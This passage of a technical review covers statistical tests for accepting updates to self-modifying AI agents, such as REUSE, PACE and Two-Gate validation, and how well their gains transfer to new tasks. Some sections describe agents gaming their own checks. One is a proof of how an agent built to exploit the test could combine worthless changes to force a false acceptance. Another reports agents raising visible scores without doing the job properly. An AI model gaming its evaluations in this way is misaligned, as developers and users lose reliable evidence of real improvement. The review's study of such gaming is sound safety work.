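All the experiments are simulations. The main one covers 90 decisions, with 30 each from Leduc and Kuhn (two simplified forms of poker) and Melting Pot (a collection of multi-agent games). Each decision is a choice among a set of candidate updates and no update. In 51 of the 90, none of the options that looked best on the test before release was among the best after release. In a separate set of 30 Leduc decisions, an average of 2.5% of apparent improvements made the agent worse when others adapted for one step, compared with 51.7% when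 they adapted for eight.

Fully testing every candidate, in a world that responds, takes a lot of resources, so Wang and colleagues propose PIVOT-KG, a method for choosing which to test. It uses earlier pairs of results from the full test and a less demanding one to estimate how far the less demanding test tends to be off. It then repeatedly runs the full test on the candidate whose result should most reduce the expected loss from a wrong choice, relative to the resources needed. In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four full tests, PIVOT-KG reduced the average loss from 0.0435 under random selection to 0.0055. In Leduc, with two full tests, the loss fell from 0.046 to 0.009. PIVOT-KG had almost no benefit in Kuhn, and the main Melting Pot result was inconclusive. In an earlier driving experiment with a single full test, it did worse than random selection.

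The reversal rates don't carry over to deployed agents. The simulations have no human users, and the researchers chose these simulations because they react to the agent. A poker opponent profits from the agent's mistakes, while most customers want a support agent to succeed, so poker is more like refund fraud than ordinary support requests. The resource-intensive tests also relied on a simulator that responds to each candidate. A shop has no such simulator of its customers, so it would have to release a candidate to get the same evidence.

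The definition still applies, and so does a rule for when the change in demand can alter a decision. If the pre-release test misjudges each candidate's gain by at most 2 points, a candidate that leads all others by more than 4 points will still be the best choice after release. Developers can therefore concentrate live tests on candidates with similar scores.

### What users have done after real upgrades

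Evidence on how people respond to upgrades is limited. Most of it comes from companies that sell coding tools or data about them, and it concerns new models, which users are more likely to notice than a small edit to a harness. None of these studies measures the distance in Corollary 14.

The only randomised experiment is about image generation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to recreate a target image in at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. People with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people changing their prompts as they saw what the model could do.

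A validation set of old requests would therefore have missed about half of the gain. When GPT-4 automatically rewrote people's prompts for DALL-E 3, 58% of the gain disappeared, so a harness that rewrites requests can interfere with what users have learned. The experiment doesn't show whether people take on harder work, because the researchers chose the target images.

There is some evidence that users of Cursor, a coding tool, have been requesting harder work. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) summarises data from 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Low-complexity messages increased by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%. If these two classes covered all messages, the share of high-complexity messages rose by at most about 8 percentage points, whatever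 the initial share. Requests for documentation grew by 62%, and those for interface design and styling by 15%.

Developers first used the better models for more work of the same kind and moved on to more complex tasks after four to six weeks. A team that checked its requests two weeks after an update could therefore miss most of the change in demand. The study had no comparison group without the new models, so other changes in the product or in the companies' work may explain part of the increase.

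The near-doubling of Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs is harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), these runs grew smoothly across model releases, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing rapidly. Anthropic can't separate the effects of harder tasks, new users and a more efficient product. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* describes users trying longer runs some time after each release. The two accounts are compatible, since a response that builds up over weeks would look smooth.

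There is even less evidence that users stop sending tasks that an agent fails at. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, novices gave up in 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The study doesn't report whether the users who gave up tried the same kind of task again later.

An upgrade can also change how much users rely on the agent. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor*, the share of Cursor developers who let agents commit code without checking it themselves rose from 10% to around 40% in a month, at about the time that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out. Even if these developers' requests stayed the same, the agent's mistakes would be more likely to reach the finished product, so a validation set that weights tasks by harm would need new weights.

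## Deciding on a self-modification with a set that is used again and again

Even if users' requests never changed, an agent that modifies itself could adopt bad updates, because it tests every new version on the same tasks. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical loop in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. A coding agent attempts the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a public set of command-line jobs, at least twice each. A second agent reads the logs and reports why each task succeeded or failed. A third uses the reports to edit the harness, and the loop repeats with the edited version. The system undoes earlier edits that didn't have the predicted effect and stores the harness with the highest score so far.

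After ten rounds over about 32 hours, the best harness solved 77.0% of the 89 tasks, up from 69.7%. The same tasks had guided every edit, and 77.0% was the highest score during the run. Some of the 7.3-point gain is probably luck, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

### Three sources of false acceptance

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) traces false acceptances in such loops to three sources. One is picking the best of several candidates. In the earlier example with 20 candidates, this made a version no better than the current agent score about 12 points higher.

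Testing in many rounds also leads to false acceptances. If a test wrongly accepts a worthless candidate 5% of the time, 50 independent tests of worthless candidates have a 92% chance of producing at least one false acceptance. Both problems would arise even if developers collected new tasks for every round. Statisticians usually correct for them by dividing the permitted error among all the comparisons, so each must meet a stricter standard.

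That correction fails when earlier scores on the same tasks have influenced the proposals. Suppose an agent tries 100 rewordings of its prompt on 1,000 validation tasks. None makes a real difference, but each changes the result on nine tasks, for better or worse at random. By chance, about 50 of the rewordings raise the score, by 2.5 tasks on average. If the agent combines these 50 into one candidate and they affect different tasks, the candidate solves about 123 more validation tasks than the current agent. The score rises by about 12 percentage points with no benefit to users.

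This false gain is almost six standard errors, while a test corrected for 101 comparisons requires only about 3.3. The correction assumes that nobody used results on the test tasks to choose the candidate, but the agent did.

### How REUSE works

Sun and colleagues propose a method called REUSE that allows for all three sources. Before the run, developers draw a validation set at random and keep it apart from the development tasks, which the agent may study freely. In each round, the agent proposes one or more candidates. REUSE runs each candidate and the current agent on the same validation tasks and compares them using only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails.

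If the candidate is no better than the current agent, it has at most a one-half probability of winning each task on which their results differ. REUSE therefore calculates how likely a fair coin would be to do at least as well as the candidate. Suppose the two versions get different results on 100 of 500 tasks and the candidate wins 63 of those 100. A fair coin has only a 0.6% probability of landing heads at least 63 times in 100 tosses, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

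The agent then learns only whether REUSE accepted a candidate and, if so, which one. It doesn't see scores or results on individual tasks. In the example of the 100 rewordings, REUSE would almost certainly have rejected each one, so the agent wouldn't have known which 50 to combine.

Decisions still reveal information about the validation set, because an acceptance shows that a particular change did well on it. REUSE accounts for this by counting every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. Suppose the agent proposes one candidate per round. Before round 3, there are four possible histories, since REUSE could have accepted or rejected each of the two earlier candidates. The agent would propose a particular candidate after each history, and nothing else about the validation set can influence that choice. An ordinary test is therefore valid for each of the four candidates, and REUSE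 only has to divide the permitted error among them, even though the run will reach just one.

With K candidates per round, there are C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories with p acceptances before round t. C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with an acceptance, and K^p is the number of ways to choose the winners in those rounds. Each comparison gets the error level

δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

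where α is the permitted error for the whole run, for example 5%. The extra factor of K covers the choice among the current round's candidates. The terms t(t+1) and (p+1)(p+2) make the error levels add up to no more than α, however long the run continues. With a probability of at least 95%, every change that the agent adopts during the run is then a real improvement on the distribution from which developers drew the set.

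REUSE uses half of each δ for the test and the other half to calculate a lower limit on the accepted candidate's gain. The sum of these limits is a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement, which auditors can inspect but the agent can't.

### How large a gain REUSE can detect

The price of this guarantee is that REUSE misses small improvements. For a set of n tasks, the smallest gain it can reliably detect is approximately

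√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n)

where d is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results. For 500 tasks, 20% disagreement and an overall error level of 5%, the formula gives these values:

| Round | Candidates per round | Earlier acceptances | Error level δ | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0125 | 6.4 points |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.0031 | 7.2 points |
| 50 | 4 | 0 | 0.0000025 | 10.4 points |
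| 50 | 4 | 5 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 17.4 points |

Choosing among four candidates raises the gain required for acceptance by less than one point, and waiting until round 50 raises it by about three. The five acceptances raise it by seven, because they could have happened in almost two billion ways. By then REUSE can hardly accept anything, since a candidate that disagrees with the current version on only 20% of tasks can gain at most 20 points.

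The formula is an approximation for large sets, and the exact test is slightly easier to pass. In a first test with one candidate and 100 disagreements, the candidate needs 63 wins, a measured gain of 5.2 points. At round 50, after five acceptances, a candidate needs 90 wins, a gain of 16 points.

Small gains take far more tasks to detect. For the 1.75-point gain of the support agent's candidate, REUSE would need about 6,600 tasks in the first round and about 50,000 in round 50 after five acceptances.

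Sun and colleagues show that at least some of this strictness is necessary. They consider rules that accept a candidate when its gain, relative to the variation between tasks, exceeds a threshold. If the threshold rises too slowly with the number of acceptances, an agent that sees only decisions can still cause a false acceptance. The agent attaches each worthless change to a small real improvement, sized so that REUSE-style feedback reveals whether the set happens to favour the worthless change. It then combines the favoured changes into a candidate that passes despite having no real gain.

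This proof is about an agent designed to exploit the test. An ordinary agent that tries to fix failures may learn much less from the decisions, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that studies of benchmark reuse often find less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. REUSE therefore probably requires more evidence than is necessary for most agents, but developers can't easily tell in advance how much more.

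The simplest way to keep the requirement low is to use the validation set less often. Only rounds in which REUSE runs the set count towards t, so the agent can try many ideas on development tasks and submit only the most promising one. With 500 tasks and one candidate per test, the smallest gain the fifth test can detect after three acceptances is 9.6 points, slightly more than half the figure for round 50.

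### What REUSE did in an experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on tabular classification, not on an agent that carries out tasks for users. The task was to use terrain and soil data to predict whether a patch of land had a particular type of forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a machine-learning program, such as a different learning rate or set of inputs. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated it with 30 random seeds for each acceptance rule and each of two validation-set sizes.

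They used 50,000 separate examples, which no rule could access, to check whether each adopted change had really helped. These are the results with 2,000 validation examples:

| Acceptance rule | Adopted changes | False acceptances | Final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 points |
| Highest score, building on one of the four best versions ("Elite") | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 points |
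| 5% error per candidate | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.45 points |
| 5% error divided over 1,600 comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero and still ended with almost the largest improvement. Even with a larger validation set of 10,000 examples, the simple rule of always adopting the highest score led to 71 false acceptances.

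The result is encouraging, but much of REUSE's advantage over the other strict rule comes from its use of development data. The program submitted a candidate for validation only if it had done clearly better on 20,000 development examples. In ten further runs, the program used the validation set only about four times in 200 rounds. When the researchers instead tested a candidate in every round, with 2,000 validation examples, REUSE adopted only one change per run on average. Most teams with a deployed office agent don't have 20,000 development tasks with known answers.

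None of the 97 adoptions was a false acceptance, but even if the adoptions were independent, the true false-acceptance rate could be as high as about 3%. The guaranteed minimum improvement was also far below the actual improvement. In the ten further runs, the guaranteed minimum averaged 0.74 points, while the program improved by 6.38.

The experiment is also a reason not to worry too much about false acceptances. The rule that always took the highest score made 75 but finished level with REUSE. The worst change it adopted lowered performance by 0.89 points, and later gains made up for such losses. In a separate comparison with a smaller development set, removing REUSE's final test led to six false acceptances in ten runs, but the final improvements with and without the test didn't differ significantly.

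### PACE: a bet on each task

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that can stop early. The test compares the candidate and the current agent on the same tasks and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and bets half of the current fortune on the candidate each time their results differ. A win multiplies the fortune by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The test accepts the candidate as soon as the fortune reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

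If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best. Ville's inequality, a standard theorem, then implies that the chance of the fortune ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. This limits the chance of wrongly accepting the candidate to 5%, no matter when the test stops. Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance, but a candidate with one loss needs ten wins.

The size of the bet also determines which gains PACE can detect. When half the fortune is bet, it grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. If the two versions disagree on 20% of tasks, that is a gain of about 5 points. The support agent's candidate, with a gain of 1.75 points, would win only 54% of disagreements. PACE would usually reject it, and adding tasks wouldn't help unless the developers also made the bets smaller.

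The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that proposes 100 worthless changes can expect up to five false acceptances. It also assumes that earlier scores on the same tasks haven't influenced the candidate. ZayxShawn leaves this influence to experiments, whereas REUSE accounts for it in its guarantee.

In those experiments, small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters answered grade-school maths questions while another model edited their system prompts. The agent chose its edits using the same 40 questions each time, and another 120 served as an audit. In one setting, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so removing it gave a large real gain. The usual rule, which keeps every edit that raises the score, adopted about three edits per run, 30–42% of them false. PACE adopted only the removal of the harmful instruction and needed about 18% fewer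 evaluations.

In another setting, no real improvement was available and the models' answers varied from run to run. The usual rule adopted 13–21 edits per run, and 72–100% of these were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points as a result. PACE adopted at most one edit in three runs.

These results are clear evidence about the usual rule, but weaker evidence that PACE is better than other tests. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of questions also adopted fewer than one edit per run when there was nothing to gain. The study had only three to five runs per condition, and its 120-question audit can mislabel small effects.

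PACE also missed part of a smaller gain. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, the usual rule improved the agent by 18 points and PACE by 14, although 17% of the edits the usual rule adopted were false.

### Why solved tasks belong in the set

An agent that modifies itself usually starts from its failures. Testing each change only on the tasks it is meant to fix would save time, and it would be safe if the agent could predict which other tasks the change might break. Lin and colleagues tested this ability by having the editing agent list, before each round, the tasks it expected to fix and those at risk of getting worse.

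The agent was fairly good at predicting fixes. Averaged over nine rounds, 33.7% of the tasks it expected to fix did improve (precision), and its lists included 51.4% of all improvements (recall). Random lists would have scored 6.5% and 10.6%. The agent was worse at predicting regressions. Only 11.8% of the tasks it marked as at risk got worse, and its lists included only 11.1% of all regressions. Random lists would have scored 5.6% and 5.4%.

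The random baselines also indicate how common these regressions were, because a random guess at which tasks will get worse is right about as often as tasks do get worse. In a typical round, about five of the 89 tasks got worse and about six improved. Some of these changes were chance, but a set of only failed tasks would have missed almost all of the regressions. Developers need to include tasks that the agent already solves, and rerun them after every change.

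Several recent systems do this. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) presents an agent that finds the causes of system faults. A change must first improve accuracy or cost on the cases that prompted it without making the other materially worse. It must then cause no regression on a wider set of cases, which the system resamples before each round of changes. If a change fails, the system shows the agent the failing cases and allows up to three rounds of repairs. This may rescue a useful change, but those cases are then no longer held out, so a later pass on them is weaker evidence.

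Other checks can catch a broken change but don't measure whether a change improves the agent. *ModularRSI* (2026) checks that a change is valid code, reviews it for solutions tailored to particular tasks, and runs it on two sampled tasks to find errors.

Developers should also test changes together. Lin and colleagues added parts of their final harness to the original one at a time. Long-term memory, tools and middleware (code that controls a run) raised the score by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points, or 11.1 in total, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. To account for such interactions, *Sports Agent* (2026), about a data-analysis agent, checks each edit separately, then replays the successful ones together before release. A final check ensures that the new version isn't appreciably worse than the old.

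### The Two-Gate rule

Cai and colleagues turn the distinction between failed and solved tasks into a formal test, which they call Two-Gate validation. A candidate must improve enough on tasks the current agent fails, and its success rates on tasks the current agent solves must not change too much. Because an agent's results vary between runs, the test splits each task between the two groups according to the current agent's success rate. A task it solves 80% of the time counts as 80% solved and 20% failed.

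Suppose the current agent fails 30% of the time, and a candidate raises success on the failed tasks by 30 points on average. This adds 0.30 × 30 = 9 points to the overall score. On the solved tasks, success rates change by 5 points on average, some up and some down. If all these changes were losses, they would lower the overall score by 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 points, so the overall gain is at least 5.5 points. The rule accepts the candidate only if this lower bound is still positive after subtracting an allowance for sampling error.

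The procedure needs new reference data after every adoption because the new agent solves and fails different tasks than the old one, so developers must keep finding and scoring new tasks. With REUSE, they can keep the same set, but the gain required for adoption keeps growing.

The rule's main weakness is that it treats every change on solved tasks as a possible loss. Suppose it allows an average change of 5 points, and the current agent already succeeds on 96% of tasks. A perfect candidate could add only 4 points, but the rule deducts up to 0.96 × 5 = 4.8, so it rejects every candidate. Cai and colleagues propose deducting only the losses measured for the particular candidate. Their alternative can still accept improvements at such high success rates, although the remaining gains become smaller and take more runs to confirm.

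Their experiment shows how many promising changes such a test can reject. They used three methods to generate 288 proposed changes to a harness and tested them on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. The target was a contribution of at least 5 points from failed tasks and an average change of at most 50 points on solved ones. To pass validation, a proposal had to meet both limits after allowing for sampling error. Each of the four experimental settings had 48 validation tasks and 56 separate audit tasks.

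About 95 of the 288 proposals met the target on the audit tasks (38.5%, 26.0% and 34.4% of those from the three methods). Only two of the 288 passed validation, and both also met the target on the audit tasks.

The 93 proposals may not all be real improvements. The audit percentages don't allow for sampling error, and the 90% interval for the highest runs from 13.5% to 64.6%. The limit of 50 points on solved tasks is also so loose that a proposal could add 5 points on failed tasks, lose far more on solved ones, and still meet the target.

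Cai and colleagues found one improvement that validation had missed. Additional runs on the audit tasks showed with 95% confidence that the change raised the overall success rate there by at least 5.6 points. In the original validation, its estimated contribution from failed tasks was 14.6 points, above the required 5. But with only 48 tasks, the lower limit on that estimate was 3.8, so the change failed validation.

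### Caution and missed improvements

A strict test protects users from bad updates but also rejects some good ones. Which matters more depends on how many worthless changes the agent proposes for each useful one.

Suppose an agent tests each candidate on the same 500 tasks, and each candidate's results differ from the current version's on 20% of them. The standard error of the difference in score is then 2 points. Two candidates are 5 points better than the current version, and all the others are 1 point worse. The table shows the expected total change, assuming that the effects add up and that chance errors don't influence later proposals.

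| Accept a candidate if its measured gain is | With 18 worse candidates | With 200 worse candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | +4.4 points | −52 points |
| Above 3.3 points (5% error per candidate) | +7.7 points | +4.8 points |
| Above 5.2 points | +4.6 points | +4.4 points |

Accepting any change that raises the score works tolerably well when there are few proposals, but very badly when there are many. The strictest rule is safe in both cases but rejects about half of the useful changes. The middle rule is the best choice here, though its advantage almost disappears as the number of bad proposals grows. A team that reviews a handful of carefully designed changes can therefore use a more lenient test than an agent that generates hundreds overnight.

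The harm from each kind of mistake matters too. If the agent handles payments or medical records, a small loss on an important type of task can outweigh several missed gains. An error level of 5% per candidate is probably strict enough for a change to the tone of its replies, which developers can easily undo. ZayxShawn likewise advises a less strict error level or more validation tasks when real gains are likely to be small and missing one would be more harmful than a false acceptance.

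Rejection also needn't be final. The missed improvement on DS-1000 had a high estimate with a wide margin of error, which was not evidence that the change was useless. Developers can keep such candidates and test them again when they have more tasks. If they use the same set, REUSE has to count the retest as another test.

### A guarantee for the set's own tasks

All these guarantees apply to the distribution that developers drew the validation set from, and users' future tasks may come from a different one. REUSE could correctly accept the support agent's candidate because it gained 1.75 points on past requests, but the candidate would still do harm if disputed charges became common enough.

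Lowering the permitted error from 5% to 0.1% wouldn't prevent this, because the measured gain on past requests wasn't due to chance. Hiding every score from the agent wouldn't help either. As ZayxShawn says of PACE, the test can't certify improvements that the validation set can't detect. It also can't detect losses on kinds of task that the set leaves out.

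## Checking whether a gain carries over to tasks outside the set

Developers can calculate how much of a candidate's measured gain is guaranteed to remain when users' tasks differ from the validation set by a given amount. If they can't put a limit on that difference, they can test the candidate on tasks unlike those used to develop it.

### What a certified gain is worth in use

Cai and colleagues give the calculation in their Theorem 11. Their Theorem 10, which subtracts cumulative shifts from cumulative gains, assumes that each round's test tasks come from the distribution users are sending at the time. Theorem 11 drops this assumption. For one round of self-modification, it says that

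expected change in use ≥ certified gain − 2 × error probability − shift − 2 × mismatch

The certified gain is the test's lower limit on an adopted candidate's improvement, averaged over all possible outcomes of the round and counted as zero when the agent adopts nothing. The error probability is the chance of adopting a candidate whose true gain is below the test's lower limit. The shift is the total variation distance between the distributions of users' tasks in this round and the next. The mismatch is the largest possible difference between an agent's score on the test distribution and its score in use.

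Suppose the certified gain is 0.03 (3 percentage points), the error probability 0.005, the shift 0.01 and the mismatch 0.02. The limit is then 0.03 − 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, so no gain is guaranteed and a loss of up to 3 percentage points remains possible.

The mismatch counts twice because a gain is the difference between two scores, and both can be off. Suppose the current agent scores 70% on the test and 72% in use, while the candidate scores 73% on the test and 71% in use. Each test score is off by only 2 points, but a 3-point gain on the test is a 1-point loss in use. The error probability is also doubled because scores run from 0 to 1, so if the test is wrong, users could miss out on a certified gain of up to 1 and also suffer a real loss of up to 1.

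A negative limit doesn't show that the candidate does harm. If users' tasks are harder than the test tasks, both agents might score 2 points lower in use, at 68% and 71%, and the 3-point gain would be unchanged. The theorem allows for the two agents' scores to be off in opposite directions because it includes no information about the direction of the errors. Developers with results for each task type can often calculate a tighter limit. If the total variation distance between test and use is 0.02 and the candidate's gain varies by at most 20 points across task types, the mismatch can change the measured gain by at most 0.4 points, instead of the 4 points deducted under the theorem.

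The theorem deducts the mismatch in every round, which can be far too strict over several rounds. For ten rounds with the same figures but no shift, it gives a limit of 10 × (0.03 − 0.01 − 0.04) = −0.20. But if the test distribution and users' tasks stay the same throughout, developers can compare just the first and last agents and deduct the mismatch only twice in total. The limit is then 10 × 0.02 − 0.04 = +0.16. Deducting the mismatch every round makes sense when developers collect a new test set each time, since each set may be unrepresentative in its own way.

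### New tasks from the same benchmark

Developers can't calculate a useful limit for task types they have never tested, so they need experiments. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) ran one in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. They gave three methods 200 runs each to improve the same agent on 12 tasks with a 15-minute time limit. They then tested the resulting agents on those tasks and on 10 new ones with a 30-minute limit. In a second round, each method got another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22 tasks.

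Two of the methods were GEPA, which here changed only the system prompt, and Meta-Harness, which changed only the code. The third, RELAI-VCL, could change both and rejected any edit that broke a task the agent already solved. The final tests ran each task twice, so the percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of successful runs:

| Agent | 12 old tasks (24 runs) | 10 new tasks (20 runs) | All tasks (44 runs) | All tasks after second round |
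|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent | 15 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 14 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 32 | 34 |

Wang and colleagues measure transfer on all 22 tasks, including the 12 that guided the changes. By that measure, GEPA's agent succeeded in one fewer run than the unchanged agent (54.5% against 56.8%). This combined score understates its loss on the new tasks, where it succeeded in three fewer runs, because it gained two runs on the old tasks. RELAI-VCL has the highest overall score, but Meta-Harness succeeded in one more run than RELAI-VCL on the new tasks.

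GEPA's prompt plausibly explains its result. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and included three lessons about particular tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. One lesson named the web page that a server task's test would request and the folder where the page should be. That lesson can't help with a protein design task. Meta-Harness made the agent better at recognising when a command had finished and at handling malformed tool calls, which can matter in any command-line task.

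There are too few runs to confirm this explanation. With 20 runs per agent, the standard error of a difference is about 15 points, even if two runs of the same task are independent. GEPA's loss on the new tasks is 15 points and Meta-Harness's gain is 20, so chance could account for either. The paper also reports only one optimisation run per method, and a second run could have produced different edits.

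In the second round, GEPA recovered once it could learn from the new tasks, and its prompt grew to 195 lines with two more task-specific lessons. Meta-Harness got worse because it replaced its existing agent with a new candidate, even though all the new candidates scored lower.

RELAI-VCL improved again. Wang and colleagues link this to its rule against breaking solved tasks, suggesting that an edit that fixes one task without breaking others is less likely to be a narrow shortcut. That is reasonable, but RELAI-VCL could also change more parts of the harness than the other two methods, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of that extra freedom. All three researchers work for the company that develops RELAI-VCL.

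### How new is a new task?

A new task can be another example of a familiar kind, a harder example, or a different kind of work. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) test these cases separately. They call a gain self-improvement to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulty levels and tasks that the agent did not see while it was being improved. They call a gain confined to the training instances task fitting.

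The evaluation used six games because a program can generate fresh instances of most of them and raise the difficulty in a controlled way. Two games test planning (running a farm and fighting card battles), two test reasoning (finding mines and working out hidden rules in a text adventure), and two test exploration (collecting resources in Minecraft and escaping from mazes). Each of three methods modified an agent on each game, giving 18 combinations of method and game. ACE collects written advice in a playbook, AHE is Lin and colleagues' loop for editing the agent's harness, and HyperAgents edits the agent's code.

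| What was new in the test | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the agent replayed an earlier task | 10 of 18 |
| The instance | 16 of 18 |
| The instance, at a higher difficulty | 14 of 18 |
| The game, within the same category | 9 of 18 |
| The game and the category (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because replays took place during training, when the agent had made only some of its changes. In the next three rows, gains became less reliable as the tasks became less familiar. On a different game in the same category, seven combinations got worse and two stayed the same.

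Transfer also depended on the direction. All three methods got better at finding mines after training on the text adventure, but got worse at the text adventure after training on mines. HyperAgents scored 1.191 on the farm game after training on card battles, slightly above the 1.179 it reached after training on the farm game itself. Training on the farm game didn't improve its score on card battles (0.597 before and 0.596 after). Knowing that two types of task call for the same broad ability therefore isn't enough to tell whether a gain will carry over from one to the other.

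Harder instances could also change which agent was best. HyperAgents scored 1.179 and AHE 1.080 on farms of the training difficulty, but on harder farms AHE led by 1.069 to 0.942. Developers who chose between the two based on the easier farms would have picked the weaker agent for the harder ones.

Variety in the training tasks also mattered. HyperAgents scored 1.433 on new card battles after training on random battles of medium difficulty, but 0.772 after training repeatedly on a single battle. On harder battles, the scores were 1.314 and 0.507. In the text adventure, training on a single instance was slightly better at medium difficulty (0.100 versus 0.085). Xu and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores, and the two exploration games have only five test tasks each, so some of the small gains and losses in the table are probably due to chance.

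### A large gain in an unfamiliar field

The best evidence for broad transfer comes from an agent that improves code to raise a measured score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the agent worked on tasks from three areas: training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for combinatorial puzzles, and improving other agents' harnesses. In the outer loop, a second agent proposed changes to the first agent's code.

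Two features of the design made overfitting less likely. The inner agent saw one score while it worked, but the outer loop evaluated its solutions on separate, private data. Every version also had the same budget, so none could win by spending more. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, which raised the private score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco AI, the researchers' company, had developed over two years scored 0.749.

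Srikanth and colleagues then ran the agents on four benchmarks that they had not used to choose the rewrites. Three covered familiar areas, with 10, 22 and 18 tasks. In the fourth, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. On all four, the final version beat the starting version and matched or beat the company's own agent.

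Some of the largest gains came on weather forecasting. The researchers ran the final version and the version from step 47 three times each. All six runs made the same family of changes to the weather model's numerical methods, with almost identical results. The starting version and the company's agent each found a comparable solution in at most one of three runs. Task fitting can't easily explain this, since the loop had never selected a rewrite for its performance on weather models.

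Three consistent runs show that the agents reliably do well on weather forecasting, but results on one task can't show how often they would do well in other new fields. Although the subject was new, the agent again had to edit code to raise a score within a budget. The accepted rewrites included a new way of searching through candidate solutions and better ways of managing the agent's memory, which are useful for any task of that form. But when an online shop launches a warranty plan, its support agent has to follow rules it has never seen, and a better search method may not help.

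The later rewrites didn't help everywhere. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on weather forecasting and on the machine-learning engineering benchmark, even though the private score had kept rising between the two. Developers who watched only that score would have expected the final version to be better on every task.

The agents also improved in a way that nobody had selected for. Srikanth and colleagues gave them tasks from an area outside the selection set, writing low-level code for computer chips, and measured how often they raised their visible score without doing the job properly. The rate fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the company's own agent.

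### Repeated runs and the order of tasks

An agent that learns as it works can end up in different states after the same tasks, because an early success or failure affects what it writes into memory, and the memory affects later attempts. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, using web-browsing tasks from three benchmarks. They tested two methods that add to a written memory and leave the rest of the harness unchanged. Agent Workflow Memory stores the steps of successful attempts, and ReasoningBank stores more general lessons from successes and failures.

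Each setting had three runs. On 180 tasks about the code-hosting service GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across two methods and 12 groups of tasks, memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. A fair coin would land heads at least 17 times in 24 flips only about 3% of the time, but the comparisons aren't independent, because both methods are compared with the same runs without memory. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of variation.

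The order of the tasks had a larger effect on the average. On WebArena, a set of 812 browsing tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3% in the default order, a gain of 1.5 points that isn't statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. Users don't send their requests in order of difficulty, but the default order happened to start with easy tasks, on which the agent without memory succeeded about 75% of the time, and move on to harder ones, on which it succeeded less than 40% of the time.

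One reason for the losses may be that the agent's memories contained advice suited to a different environment. The agent could use only a browser, but it repeatedly advised itself to use a programming interface. Ye and colleagues then gave the component that writes the memories more feedback and clearer information about the environment and each task's goals. This recovered 31% of the loss under shuffled orders, but most of the loss remains unexplained.

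Shuffling is only possible when tasks are independent. In office work, a later task often needs a file or decision from an earlier one. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds long streams of such tasks and runs each under three conditions. Reset clears the agent's files and memory before every task. Frozen keeps them but turns off the learning step after each task. Evolving keeps them and allows learning. Comparing Frozen with Reset shows the value of keeping earlier work, and comparing Evolving with Frozen shows what learning adds. Developers who compared only Evolving with Reset could mistake the benefit of a saved spreadsheet for an improvement in the agent.

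In these tests, learning updates didn't consistently improve later performance, and gains in some domains and streams didn't necessarily extend to others. The results are descriptive, because Chen and colleagues have no estimate of the variation between repeated runs, and some runs used different software versions. A few agents had no learning step to turn on, so any difference between their Frozen and Evolving results must have another cause, such as chance. Those differences give a rough idea of how large a difference has to be before it suggests an effect of learning.

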